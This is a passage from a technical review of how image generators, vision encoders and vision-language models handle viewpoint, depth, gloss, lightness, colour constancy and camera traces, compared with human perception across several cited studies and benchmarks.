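To test the effect on pictures, Ding ran PixArt-α's steps backwards on renders of new scenes to find noisy images from which the model would reproduce the renders. Ding then had the model regenerate each picture while holding the plane at a new viewing direction, at every step and in blocks 2 to 12. Ding measured the view in each result by finding the most similar render of the same scene.

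When Ding requested a 90° turn, the view moved by 1.9° on average and 7.2° at most. For a 180° turn, it moved by 1.0° on average. The spheres' sizes confirm that the camera hardly moved. In the true renders, a 90° turn typically reduced the ratio of the blue sphere's area to the red one's by about 61%, but in the edited pictures the ratio typically rose by about 7%.

Ding attributes this to the plane's location. The two spheres take up about 5% of the image. The camera's direction also determines the lines of the floor, the shadows and the relative sizes of the spheres, and most of the patches that carry this evidence were not edited, so they still fit the old view. In an ordinary picture, the camera's direction affects the patches on the spheres, so a probe can read it there, but changing those patches doesn't necessarily rearrange the rest of the scene.

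A second experiment supports this explanation. Ding adjusted the noisy image at each step, instead of overwriting the activations, to bring a probe's output closer to a turn of 90°. With a strong enough adjustment, the probe's output came within 10° of the target, but the camera in the picture still didn't move. The spheres changed colour, and stronger adjustments spoiled the floor and the lighting.

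Because the probe reads only the patches on the spheres, 42% of the total adjustment to the image fell on the spheres. The floor and background cover about 90% of the image but received 52%, about one-fourteenth as much adjustment per unit area as the spheres. Repainting the spheres was the easiest way to change the probe's output, while redrawing the floor in a new perspective would have required large, coordinated changes.

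The failure is evidence about this plane, but it doesn't show that PixArt-α lacks an internal variable that controls the camera. Such a variable might be spread across all the patches, and Ding edited only those on the spheres. The starting images may also have biased the results toward the old view, since they were chosen to reproduce the original picture. Editing every patch, or starting from fresh noise, would test these possibilities.

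### Depth edits in Stable Diffusion

Edits to depth have been more successful. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that linear probes could read depth from Stable Diffusion's activations and separate the main object from the background. They report that editing these representations affects the generated picture, which suggests that the model uses them to generate images.

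The difference between the two variables could explain the contrast. Depth has a value at every point in the picture, so a depth probe covers the whole scene and an edit can change the activations wherever the picture has to change. To bring a chair forward, the model mostly has to redraw the chair and the area around it. The viewing direction is a single angle for the entire scene. Ding read it at two small squares, but changing the angle requires redrawing the floor, the shadows and the sizes of objects throughout the picture. The studies also used different generators and editing methods, so the choice of variable may not fully explain the contrast.

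Successful depth edits don't establish that Stable Diffusion separates objects from viewing conditions, because depth depends on both. The distance from the camera to a chair changes when someone moves the chair or when the photographer steps back. An edit would be evidence of separation only if it changed the chair's distance while keeping its real size, colour and material the same.

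## Gloss, lightness and colour judgements compared with human ones

People don't fully separate objects from viewing conditions either. If the bumps on a shiny surface get deeper while its material stays the same, most people see it as glossier. Such mistakes are useful for comparing models with people. A model that makes the same mistakes as people on the same pictures probably has something in common with them in how it works, whereas their correct answers would match even if they worked very differently.

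### Why shape and light change apparent gloss

Gloss is the impression of shine that comes from mirror-like reflections. The physical property behind it is specular reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects as a mirror would. The brightness of a highlight also depends on the surroundings:

light added by the highlight = specular reflectance × brightness of whatever the surface mirrors.

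A surface with a specular reflectance of 0.08 adds 40 units of light where it mirrors a window of 500 units, but only 8 where it mirrors a wall of 100 units. A much duller surface, with a specular reflectance of 0.016, also adds 8 units where it mirrors the window.

Shape affects how glossy a surface looks because it determines what the surface mirrors. A flat sheet mirrors only a small part of its surroundings, and if that part is dim, the sheet looks matte. A bumpy sheet faces many directions, so some of its slopes are likely to mirror a window or a lamp.

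### Networks that learned gloss without labels

Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces with high or low gloss. They varied the surface colour, the depth of the bumps and the light field, a recording of the light that arrives from every direction at a real place. They trained ten networks, each from different random starting weights, to compress a picture into ten numbers and predict its pixels one by one from those numbers and the earlier pixels. These networks received no labels for material, light or shape. For comparison, ten supervised networks learned to label the same pictures as high or low gloss.

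A linear probe on the ten numbers classified the gloss of new pictures correctly 99.3% of the time, almost the same as for the supervised networks (99.4%). Probes also read the light field and the depth of the bumps more accurately from the ten numbers than from the supervised networks. But the separation was partial. In a two-dimensional map of one network's embeddings, the glossy pictures formed groups according to their lighting, while the matte ones formed a single large group. The effect of lighting on the embedding therefore seems to depend on the material.

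Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The unsupervised networks' gloss estimates predicted the average ratings with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.40 for the supervised networks and 0.73 for the true specular reflectance. Because the unsupervised networks' estimates predicted the ratings better than the true reflectance did, they must include some of the same errors people make.

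To test whether networks misjudge gloss as people do, Storrs and colleagues rendered sequences of seven pictures in which only the depth of the bumps changed. A correct observer would judge all seven equally glossy. People usually found the deeper bumps glossier, although in 7 of the 20 sequences the gloss peaked at an intermediate depth. The unsupervised networks predicted these patterns with a median R² of 0.71. The supervised networks scored −1.45, much worse than a constant guess. The researchers had chosen sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection.

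They also had the unsupervised networks generate new images at different points along the probe's gloss direction. People ranked these images in the expected order, from matte to glossy. Unlike Ding's edits to the viewing direction, these edits changed the image as intended.

Storrs and colleagues suggest that brains, like their networks, learn which regularities make images easy to summarise and predict. Different physical causes produce different regularities, so learning them partly separates the causes, and the mistakes occur where the separation is incomplete. Ambiguity in the images can't fully explain the mistakes, because the supervised networks recovered the gloss level almost perfectly.

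### One filter that predicts people's judgements

Five years later, *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, including Storrs and Fleming, 2026) made part of this explanation less convincing. The study used 3,888 pictures, which combined 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints. Online, 295 people adjusted the gloss of a reference object until it matched the object in each picture. Their average settings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true specular reflectance. But the median correlation between one person's settings and the average of the others was 0.86, so people mostly made the same mistakes.

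The researchers trained some networks to predict people's settings and others to predict the true reflectance. The smallest network had a single filter, a 15 × 15 pixel grid that slides across the picture. Its gloss estimate was the filter's strongest response plus a constant. On shapes or lighting left out of its training, its estimates correlated with people's settings at 0.65 on average, about three-quarters of the agreement between people. Three-layer networks did better.

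Predicting the true reflectance was much harder. A three-layer network's correlation with it stayed below 0.70 even with about 380,000 extra training pictures. ResNet-18, a much deeper network, reached about 0.9 with the extra pictures, but its correlation with people's settings was below 0.5. That is roughly what to expect if the network's remaining errors were unrelated to people's. People's settings had a correlation of 0.52 with the true reflectance, so the expected correlation between the network and people would be 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47.

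The single filter combines a bright blob with diagonal ridges, so it responds strongly to highlights. It has no separate representation of material, shape or light, yet it predicts people's mistakes fairly well. A match with people's gloss judgements is therefore weak evidence that a model partly separates these causes, and the same applies to the unsupervised networks. Storrs and colleagues found that the area, contrast and sharpness of the highlights could be read from one of those networks. In the layer before the ten numbers, a weighted sum of these three measures had a correlation of 0.80 with the network's gloss estimates.

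To people, a highlight that doesn't fit the bumps beneath it looks more like a mark on the surface than a reflection. But when Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights sideways, the unsupervised networks' gloss estimates hardly changed. Storrs and colleagues attribute this to training pictures that contained little information about three-dimensional shape. When Morimoto and colleagues shifted or rotated the highlights, the single-filter network usually gave lower gloss estimates, but rotation raised the estimate for about 20% of the pictures.

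None of this rules out the idea that people learn to judge gloss without labels. Morimoto and colleagues fitted their networks to human answers, so the networks can show which image features predict those answers but not why people use them. One possible reason, suggested by the unsupervised networks, is that highlights efficiently summarise how pictures of surfaces differ. It is unclear whether the mistakes come from separating causes incompletely or from using a simple measure of highlights without trying to separate causes.

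The two sets of pictures also differed a lot, with true reflectance accounting for 73% of the variation in people's ratings in the first study but only about 27% (0.52²) in the second. Running the unsupervised networks on the newer pictures would be a harder test of the original explanation.

The low correlation of 0.52 means that the choice of labels matters for probes. A gloss probe fitted to people's ratings has a different target from one fitted to values from a rendering program, and it could score well just by detecting highlights. This shortcut also works on photographs. The single-filter network sorted 185 photographs of everyday materials into matte and glossy with 91.9% agreement with people, while a three-layer network that had done better on the rendered pictures reached only 71.9%.

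### Networks that see lightness illusions

Lightness is how light or dark a surface looks. In a common type of illusion, two patches have the same pixel value, but the one that seems to be in shadow looks lighter. Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2023), in *A deep convolutional neural network trained to infer surface reflectance is deceived*, describe the long-standing view that such illusions are by-products of lightness constancy. If both patches have the value 60, and the picture suggests 150 units of light on one and 75 on the other, a system that estimates reflectance will divide 60 by the amount of light and get 0.4 for the first patch and 0.8 for the second. Those answers are right for the scene the picture seems to show and wrong only for the flat picture itself.

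This view predicts that a network trained to estimate reflectance will be subject to the illusions too, even if it never trained on them. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, found this with small networks trained on artificial scenes. The networks made errors like those people make when a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background. Only networks trained on three-dimensional scenes reproduced White's illusion, in which grey bars among black and white stripes look more like the stripes beside them.

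*A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions* (2026) extends the test to a modern deep network. According to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*, the network often judged identical patches to be different when they seemed to be under different lighting, as people do. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the same system to clean up blurred or distorted images instead. The illusion therefore depends on the network's training task as well as its architecture. Richard Murray, who leads the laboratory, says the researchers don't really know why artificial and human vision are similar in this way.

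This network makes human-like mistakes even though it learned from true reflectance values, whereas the gloss results might have suggested that only unsupervised networks make them. One reason for the difference may be that the two kinds of mistake arise in different situations. The gloss mistakes concern the material of a rendered surface, and the right answer is often recoverable from the picture. The lightness illusions occur in pictures where the usual way of recovering reflectance gives a sensible answer about an imagined scene, so a network can learn to estimate reflectance accurately and still produce the illusions.

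Researchers often judge models by how many illusions they reproduce. *Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes*, for example, uses a set that includes the argyle, snake and White's illusions. Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025), in *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*, point out that such a count treats every illusion as an independent test, although some may be related. A model that reproduces three illusions with the same cause has passed only one test.

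Networks and people can also reach similar answers from different evidence. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, had nine people adjust a patch in brighter light until it seemed to have the same lightness as a patch in dimmer light. They scored the matches with the Thouless ratio, named after the psychologist who studied tilted circles:

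ratio = log(chosen reflectance / equal-light reflectance) / log(true reflectance / equal-light reflectance).

The equal-light reflectance would make the adjustable patch send as much light to the eye as the more dimly lit patch. If the dimly lit patch has a reflectance of 0.4 and the adjustable patch gets twice as much light, the equal-light answer is 0.2 (a ratio of 0) and the correct answer is 0.4 (a ratio of 1). People's average ratio was 0.32, equivalent to choosing about 0.25 in this example. Flachot and colleagues suggest that the simple artificial scenes may have contributed to this low ratio.

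Their network did better than people on the same images. To find out why, the researchers removed different kinds of evidence. People's matches suffered most when the contrast between each patch and its immediate surroundings was made uninformative. The network depended mainly on shading and shadows, and several people said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the shadows were sometimes missing. A model of this kind therefore need not use the same evidence as people, even though a network trained in the same laboratory reproduces human illusions.

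A follow-up experiment found that the network could learn to achieve constancy by using a rendering flaw that made no difference to people. Ray tracing, a common rendering method, leaves a fine grain in the image that varies with the amount of light. A reflectance probe tested on rendered scenes could therefore pass under new lamps by relying on this grain. Rendering the same scenes with a second method would help to rule this out.

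### Stable colours without a good estimate of the light

People apparently don't need to estimate the colour of the light and correct for it to judge a surface's colour. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, cite several experiments in which people judged surface colours consistently under different lights but gave inaccurate and variable estimates of the light itself.

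One possible explanation is that people rely on relations between surfaces, such as the constant ratio between the light reflected by the white card and by the grey one beside it. The same comparison at several wavelengths would work for colour.

In the experiments that Heidari-Gorji and colleagues modelled, 20 people in virtual-reality headsets memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, then looked for it among five lizards under coloured light. A constancy score of 100 meant choosing the lizard with the same surface as the original, and 0 meant choosing the one that sent the same light to the eye as the original had. The experimenters also removed or falsified various cues to the colour of the light.

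The model, a network that predicts surface colour at each pixel, did the same task. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues had retrained its last part on the unaltered scenes. The table gives the change in constancy score for each missing cue:

| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Model, indoors | People, outdoors | Model, outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed colour behind the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
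| Added a bright surface that always looks neutral | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.2 |
| Shifted the average colour by adding objects | −23.3 | −37.1 | −13.6 | −64.0 |
| Shifted the average colour by changing existing surfaces | −75.7 | −87.1 | −72.9 | −78.4 |

Both people and the model did worst when the colours of existing surfaces changed to offset the colour of the light. The model matched people better overall than six other methods, most of which estimate the light from simple image statistics. But it was much more sensitive to added objects than people were, especially outdoors. Across all conditions, its typical error in predicting people's scores was 1.14 times the standard deviation of those scores, so always guessing people's average would have been slightly more accurate. Indoors, its error was 0.89 times the standard deviation.

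The model has no separate step for estimating the light, but its hidden layers may still represent it, and a probe could test whether they do. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* similarly trains networks to name the surface colours of floating objects under many lights. In those scenes, changing the light often altered the colour reaching the camera by more than the difference between neighbouring surface colours.

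If surface colour can stay stable without a good estimate of the light, neither the success nor the failure of a lighting probe is evidence of whether a model has colour constancy. A probe may succeed by detecting lighting information that the model does not use.

### The Dress in several encoders

The comparisons so far have been with the average person, but people sometimes disagree, most famously over The Dress, a 2015 photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The usual explanation is that they make different assumptions about the light. The bluish pixels could come from white cloth in bluish shade or from blue cloth in more neutral or yellowish light.

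In *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of this ambiguity in frozen encoders. If a slight shift in the photograph's colours raises the probability that the cloth is white from 49% to 51%, the most likely explanation jumps from blue to white. A network that can only change its output smoothly would have to change it very quickly near that point. The researchers argue that in an encoder this should appear as a sharp bend in the path of the embedding.

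Researchers made 75 versions of the dress photograph, ranging from a warm to a cool colour cast, and measured how sharply the path of CLIP's embeddings bent at each step. The curvature peaked at 73 at a colour temperature of 6,473 kelvin, close to standard daylight at 6,504 kelvin. For a computer-generated picture of another dress, the curvature peaked at 35, at a different colour temperature. DINOv2 also had a sharp peak, DINOv1 had a weaker one, and MAE had the flattest curve.

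The location of the peak may have a simpler explanation. The procedure leaves the photograph unaltered at 6,504 kelvin, so the path bends right beside the original. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which may well have included many copies of this photograph because it went viral in 2015. The path could bend there because the original appeared often in the training data, rather than because its lighting is ambiguous. One control picture can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would repeat the measurement on many ordinary photographs and on some equally famous ones with unambiguous colours.

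The bend also differs from the human disagreement because people disagree about a single photograph, while Chen and colleagues followed a single encoder through many versions of the photograph. None of the measurements shows whether an encoder represents the cloth as blue or white. To find out, a researcher could fit a surface-colour probe to each encoder using clothes under known lights, then apply it to the original photograph.

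### Colour thresholds

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, compared 50 pretrained encoders with people on the smallest colour differences they can distinguish. People can't tell a reference colour from the colours in a roughly elliptical region around it. For each reference, the researchers took 250 colours inside this region and 250 outside it, then selected the 250 whose embeddings were closest to the reference's. The score was the number of colours that were both selected and inside the region, divided by the number that were either, so a perfect match would score 1.

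The best encoder scored about 0.22, and the researchers conclude that agreement with people is weak. But choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 of them inside the human region, which gives a score of 125/375, or 0.33. If the researchers followed the published procedure, every encoder did worse than chance, which would mean that embeddings tend to place colours outside the ellipse closer to the reference than those inside it. That is hard to believe, so the procedure they used may differ from the published one. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the scores are poor evidence of how human-like the encoders are. The finding that self-supervised encoders generally did better than supervised ones is uncertain for the same reason.

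Ehab and colleagues also report that an earlier comparison of 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours found close agreement only for CLIP models. That comparison tested the overall arrangement of colours, so a model could do well on it and still be more or less sensitive to small differences than people are. Because the threshold test used plain patches without shadows or surroundings, it can measure sensitivity to colour but not whether an encoder separates a surface's colour from that of the light.

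### When two networks differ

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights seem closest to Byrne and Hilbert's two viewers of one chip, because they share the same scene, view and training. In Storrs and colleagues' gloss study, ten such networks had almost the same decoding accuracy and made broadly similar predictions. Morimoto and colleagues' 24 single-filter networks all developed a bright blob with diagonal ridges, although nine had two clear ridges and the others had one. Those networks also trained on partly different pictures, so their variation comes from both the pictures and the starting weights. Neither study was designed to measure how much starting weights alone change the judgement of a particular picture.

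Networks disagree only if they give different answers to the same question, so they can differ internally without disagreeing. If one network stores reflectance and illumination as (r, e) and another as (e, r), a probe fitted to the first will fail on the second, but probes fitted separately to each will give the same answers. Li found large differences between autoencoders trained from different starting points, but such differences need not affect what a probe can recover about an object.

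Cohen's argument for colour relationalism requires a disagreement in which there is no principled reason to favour either answer. When two gloss networks disagree about a rendered surface, comparing their answers with its true reflectance shows that at least one is wrong. Even The Dress fits the argument poorly, because the actual garment was blue and black. Differences in colour thresholds don't by themselves establish a disagreement, because one viewer can distinguish more shades than another without contradicting them.

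Most differences between networks in this research are therefore perceiver-relative effects that resemble the philosophical cases only in name and provide no support for relationalism. A closer analogue would be two networks that learned the same names for clear examples of blue, green and yellow but, because of their starting weights, placed pure green at different wavelengths. No measurement of the light would show which was right. Whether either network was mistaken would still depend on what its outputs mean. If an output is a prediction of the name people would give, people's answers are the standard, and a network that predicts them badly is mistaken.

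## Camera traces and constancy tests on released models

A phone and an old compact camera produce slightly different photographs of the same mug, even from the same spot and in the same light, because the devices differ in sharpening, compression and colour reproduction. These differences come from the camera, and people rarely notice them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that many widely used encoders retain traces of them. These traces can make a photograph of a different scene appear to be a better match than a second photograph of the same scene.

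### Reading the camera from the edge of a photograph

Ramos and colleagues fitted linear probes to 47 frozen encoders: 24 image-text encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, 11 supervised classifiers, and 12 self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2. They first tested for processing applied after a picture is taken. They processed each training picture with a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six kinds of JPEG compression, and fitted the probe to predict the setting from the embedding. On new pictures from ImageNet, probes on some image-text encoders identified the compression, the sharpening and the amount of resizing more than 80% of the time, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Probes on self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

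Random settings are unrelated to what a picture shows, so these probes must be detecting the processing. Cameras are harder to study because people choose them to suit their subjects. If birdwatchers favour one manufacturer, a probe could predict the manufacturer by detecting birds. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera details stored in the files. They never put the same photographer's pictures in both the training set and the test set. They also covered the central 95% of every picture before passing it to the encoder. On a picture 224 pixels wide, this leaves a border about 3 pixels wide, which is too narrow for the encoders to recognise what the picture shows.

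Probes on every image-text encoder identified the camera's manufacturer from that border more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11%. Some supervised encoders did not reach 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. These figures come from the current version of the paper, which crops all pictures to the same size before masking them. The version presented at ICCV 2025 masked 90% of each picture and handled cropping differently.

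Even at 30% the probes were usually wrong, so the trace in the border is weak. It may also come partly from the scene, since a thin border can still show blue sky or a dark room. Accuracy rose when Ramos and colleagues left more of each picture visible, and they suspect that cameras and subjects are correlated. The photographs also span 2000 to 2024, so if most of one manufacturer's cameras are old, a probe could identify them by the image size or compression typical of their time.

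A second collection, ImageNet-ES, avoids the problem of subject matter because it consists of ImageNet pictures rephotographed under many camera settings. Probes on all three families of encoder predicted aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity well above chance. But its settings cover a wider range than those on Flickr, so the differences may be easier to detect.

### When the camera outweighs the scene

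An encoder could store the type of camera without this information interfering with anything else. To test for interference, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a phone and once with a digital camera. Nearly all the phones dated from 2018 or later, and all the digital cameras from 2014 or earlier. Both devices used automatic exposure and white balance, with no flash.

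The test used one photograph of a pair as the query and compared the encoder's embeddings to find the other, the target, among a set of distractors. In one condition, the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query. In the other, they came from the same type as the target. If the camera made no difference, the two conditions should give about the same score.

Every encoder did worse when the distractors shared the query's camera type. An encoder that otherwise found the right photograph almost every time could fall below 85%. The gap was largest for image-text encoders. Among the experiments on frozen encoders, this is the clearest case of capture conditions competing with object content, because each pair has the same scene and viewpoint and differs in little except the camera.

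The result does not show that the encoders entangle the camera with the scene. Suppose an embedding has one number for the scene and another for the camera:

| Photograph | Embedding | Distance from the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query: a mug, taken with a phone | (0, 0) | |
| The same mug, taken with an old camera | (0, 4) | 4 |
| A similar mug, taken with a phone | (3, 0) | 3 |
| A similar mug, taken with an old camera | (3, 4) | 5 |

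The search returns the wrong mug if the distractor photo was taken with a phone and the right one if it was taken with an old camera. It fails because distance depends on both numbers, even though this embedding is perfectly factorized and a probe that read only the first number would never confuse the two mugs. The paired photographs show a lack of invariance. Testing whether the encoders are also entangled would require comparing the directions in which the camera and the scene move the embedding.

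Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test with image processing. The encoder classified each picture by its nearest neighbours among stored pictures. For example, they might compress a picture of a dog and all the stored pictures of other things one way, and the stored pictures of dogs another way. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and the interpolation method used for resizing had almost none. When they assigned the settings at random, however, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when every picture had the same setting. The traces therefore do most harm when they are correlated with the answer, as they might be if one clinic supplied all the pictures of a disease.

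### Why self-supervised encoders keep less

Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 learn to match crops that often also have altered colours or added blur, so training rewards them for ignoring such changes. Image-text encoders usually train without these strong alterations, known as augmentations. To test whether this explains the difference, Ramos and colleagues trained a small CLIP-type model with and without random colour changes, colour removal and blurring, both from scratch and starting from an existing model.

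When models were trained with augmentations, probes were much worse at identifying the processing, and processing interfered much less with classification. Camera details also became harder to read, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. This is fairly strong evidence that augmentations reduce the traces, because the comparison keeps the type of model and the training pictures the same. But augmentations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP trains without heavy augmentations and still retains less information about JPEG compression than some other image-text encoders. Ramos and colleagues say they can't pinpoint the source of the traces.

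Augmentations may also remove information about object properties. An encoder trained to ignore random changes of colour may learn to ignore the colour of the mug as well as the way a camera records it. The experiment did not measure this, but a probe for reflectance on the two versions of the model would show whether the traces can be removed without losing surface colour.

### Asking models about colour, size and shape

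In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the picture into vectors, an adapter converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, tested constancy by questioning such models. Despite the title, they did not fit probes to activations.

The study's questions adapt classic psychology experiments to pictures and short videos, and add some everyday scenes. They cover colour under different lights, size at different distances and shape from different angles. The current version of the study includes 155 models, whose average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. OpenAI's o1 did best overall, with 97% for shape, 82% for colour and 93% for size. GPT-4o answered all of the shape questions correctly but only 76% of the colour questions.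 The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

The comparison between shape, colour and size is uncertain. Judging by the scores, there were 30 questions about shape, 50 about colour and 156 about size, so a single question changes the shape score by more than three percentage points. The scores for each type also seem to leave out questions that a model failed to answer. Janus-Pro-7B scores 98% on colour, the highest of any model, 85% on shape and 60% on size, but its overall accuracy is 59%, lower than any of the three.

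An earlier version of the study compared 33 models with seven college students, who did better than the models on all three types. But whenever fewer than 80% of the students answered a question correctly, the researchers rewrote it and tried it on new people. This almost guaranteed high human scores, so the scores are weak evidence of how good human constancy is. The same selection could explain why people did about equally well on all three types, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that people rely on one general mechanism.

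In that version, larger models tended to do better on colour and size, but not significantly better on shape. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may already have stable representations of shape. They also offer a more modest explanation, that models may have minimal shape constancy, which only requires accumulating different views of an object, rather than robust shape constancy, which requires a single representation of the whole. A model could have the minimal kind with separate detectors for each view, like InceptionV1's for left-facing and right-facing dogs. Either explanation would predict correct answers about familiar views.

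### Matching materials in new light and on new shapes

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested newer models and many more people, comparing 420 participants with 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4. The test used rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six lighting environments. In the basic task, the viewer sees a reference object and picks which of two candidates has the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differs between the reference and the candidates. A second version adds context pictures, and a third also adds another candidate.

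These are the percentages of correct answers for people and for Qwen3.8-27B, the most accurate model on these tasks:

| Task | People, new light | Qwen3.8, new light | People, new shape | Qwen3.8, new shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two candidates | 77.3 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 74.1 |
| Two candidates with context | 74.4 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
| Three candidates with context | 62.1 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 55.8 |

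The model was slightly better than people when the light changed and clearly worse when the shape changed, possibly because each point on the reference appears at the same place in the candidates when only the light changes. A model can then compare the pictures patch by patch, but the patches no longer correspond on a new shape. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, but the difference is a reason to report constancy under new light and on new shapes separately.

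People and models found many of the same comparisons difficult. In a harder task with six candidates, Qwen3.8's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with people's. Shared difficulty is weaker evidence of similar processing than shared mistakes about gloss would be, because any observer will find it hard to distinguish two materials that look nearly identical in a picture.

In another task, the viewer decides whether two objects are made of the same material when their shape, lighting and material can all vary. Gemma-4-31B got 71% right, compared with 63% for people. But its agreement with people was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it judges materials the way people do.

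Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found that adding context lowered overall accuracy for people and for nine of the twelve models. They report that context helps both people and models with difficult materials, based on the fifth of the comparisons that each had found hardest without context. Some improvement on those comparisons would be expected even if context had no effect, because a comparison can end up in the hardest fifth partly by chance.

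### Searching for light that causes errors

Both benchmarks use lighting chosen in advance. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead searched for lighting that would make encoders fail. They took 300 photographs of everyday objects and described new lighting by the position, brightness and spread of three lamps. The image generator IC-Light redrew each photograph under that lighting. A search program tried up to 4,000 arrangements per photograph to find one that made the encoder assign a low probability to the correct label while keeping the picture similar to the original.

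The table shows the percentage of photographs that four image-text encoders classified correctly:

| Encoder | Original photograph | Random lamps | Lamps found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP (base) | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| OpenAI's CLIP (large) | 93 | 67 | 51 |
| Meta-CLIP (large) | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP (giant) | 98 | 93 | 84 |

The last column gives accuracy under the most harmful lighting the search found, so OpenCLIP's result there doesn't mean that it fails under half of all lighting. The random-lamp column is a better guide to ordinary performance, and it also shows a large drop for three of the encoders.

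Some of that drop may not come from the lighting, because IC-Light generates a new picture and may alter the object too. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, giving the originals 3.65 and the randomly relit versions between 2.2 and 2.6. Liu and colleagues did not report a control in which IC-Light redrew each photograph under its original lighting, or ask people to name the objects in the relit pictures. Without these checks, it is unclear whether some errors are reasonable responses to pictures that no longer show the object clearly.

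Liu and colleagues also tested complete vision-language models on the relit pictures. LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP as its image encoder, answered 68% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 59% with random lamps and 48% with the lamps found by the search. Pictures designed to mislead an encoder can therefore also mislead a model that uses it.

An encoder's robustness at classification seems to be a poor guide to how robustly the models built on it answer questions. The search lowered the classification accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP by 42 percentage points and that of EVA-CLIP by only 14, but the models built on the two encoders lost similar amounts when answering questions. Those using OpenAI's CLIP lost 20 to 26 points, and the two using EVA-CLIP lost 21 and 24. This may be because the questions depend on details that don't affect the category of the main object.

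### Encoder, language model or wording

A probe and a question test different parts of a vision-language model. A successful probe on the encoder doesn't show whether the language model uses the property. A correct answer suggests that the information reached the language model, unless the model could guess from general knowledge, such as the fact that most bananas are yellow. A wrong answer is harder to trace, because the encoder may have lost the property, the language model may have misinterpreted the encoder's output, or the question may have been unclear. For example, someone asked for the colour of a white wall in orange light could reasonably name either the colour of the paint or the colour the wall appears to be. Arend and Reeves's participants similarly gave different matches under different instructions.

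Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers alone can't reveal how it represents a property internally. The format of the task can also affect the score. In their task with six candidates, up to two were correct, and the models tended to select too many, which lowers a model's score even if it perceives the materials well.

The language model matters too. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four sizes of InternVL, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and reports that all four had the same encoder and training strategy. The models still differed in how often they used particular colour names. A study that tested only one of them might attribute that model's choice of names to the encoder.

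A model can also learn to answer a question it at first always got wrong. In *LAMP*, Wang and Sun (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to locate the lamp that contributed most light to a marked point in a rendered room. Without further training, it never came within half a metre of the right lamp in 1,032 attempts. After training on similar rooms, it succeeded 70.6% of the time. On a second set of rooms, the same training raised its success rate only from 0.1% to 28.5%.

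The initial score of zero is therefore poor evidence that the pictures lacked the necessary information. Part of the failure may have come from the answer format, since the task required three-dimensional coordinates in a set format and answers that a program couldn't read counted as wrong. But the later success doesn't show that the original encoder already represented the lamps, because the training changed all the model's weights. A model that fails to locate a lamp may also still have good colour constancy. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues point out that people judge surface colours consistently while estimating the light badly.

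None of these studies both fits a probe to an encoder and asks the complete model about the same property in the same pictures. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they tested the encoder by classification, and their questions to the complete models covered more than the object's category. The AppCon-Bench renders would suit a direct comparison because their surface roughness is known exactly. Researchers could fit a roughness probe to Qwen3.8's encoder using renders from five of the six lighting environments, test it on renders from the sixth, and then ask the complete model which of two surfaces in the sixth is rougher.

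If the probe succeeded but the model answered wrongly, the problem would lie in the question's wording or in a later part of the model. Rephrasing the question or adding a second probe on the adapter's output would help to tell these apart. If the first probe and the model's answer were both wrong, the encoder would be the more likely cause, although the information might still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. A correct answer despite a failed probe would suggest such a form, provided that the model couldn't have guessed the answer from what the object was.
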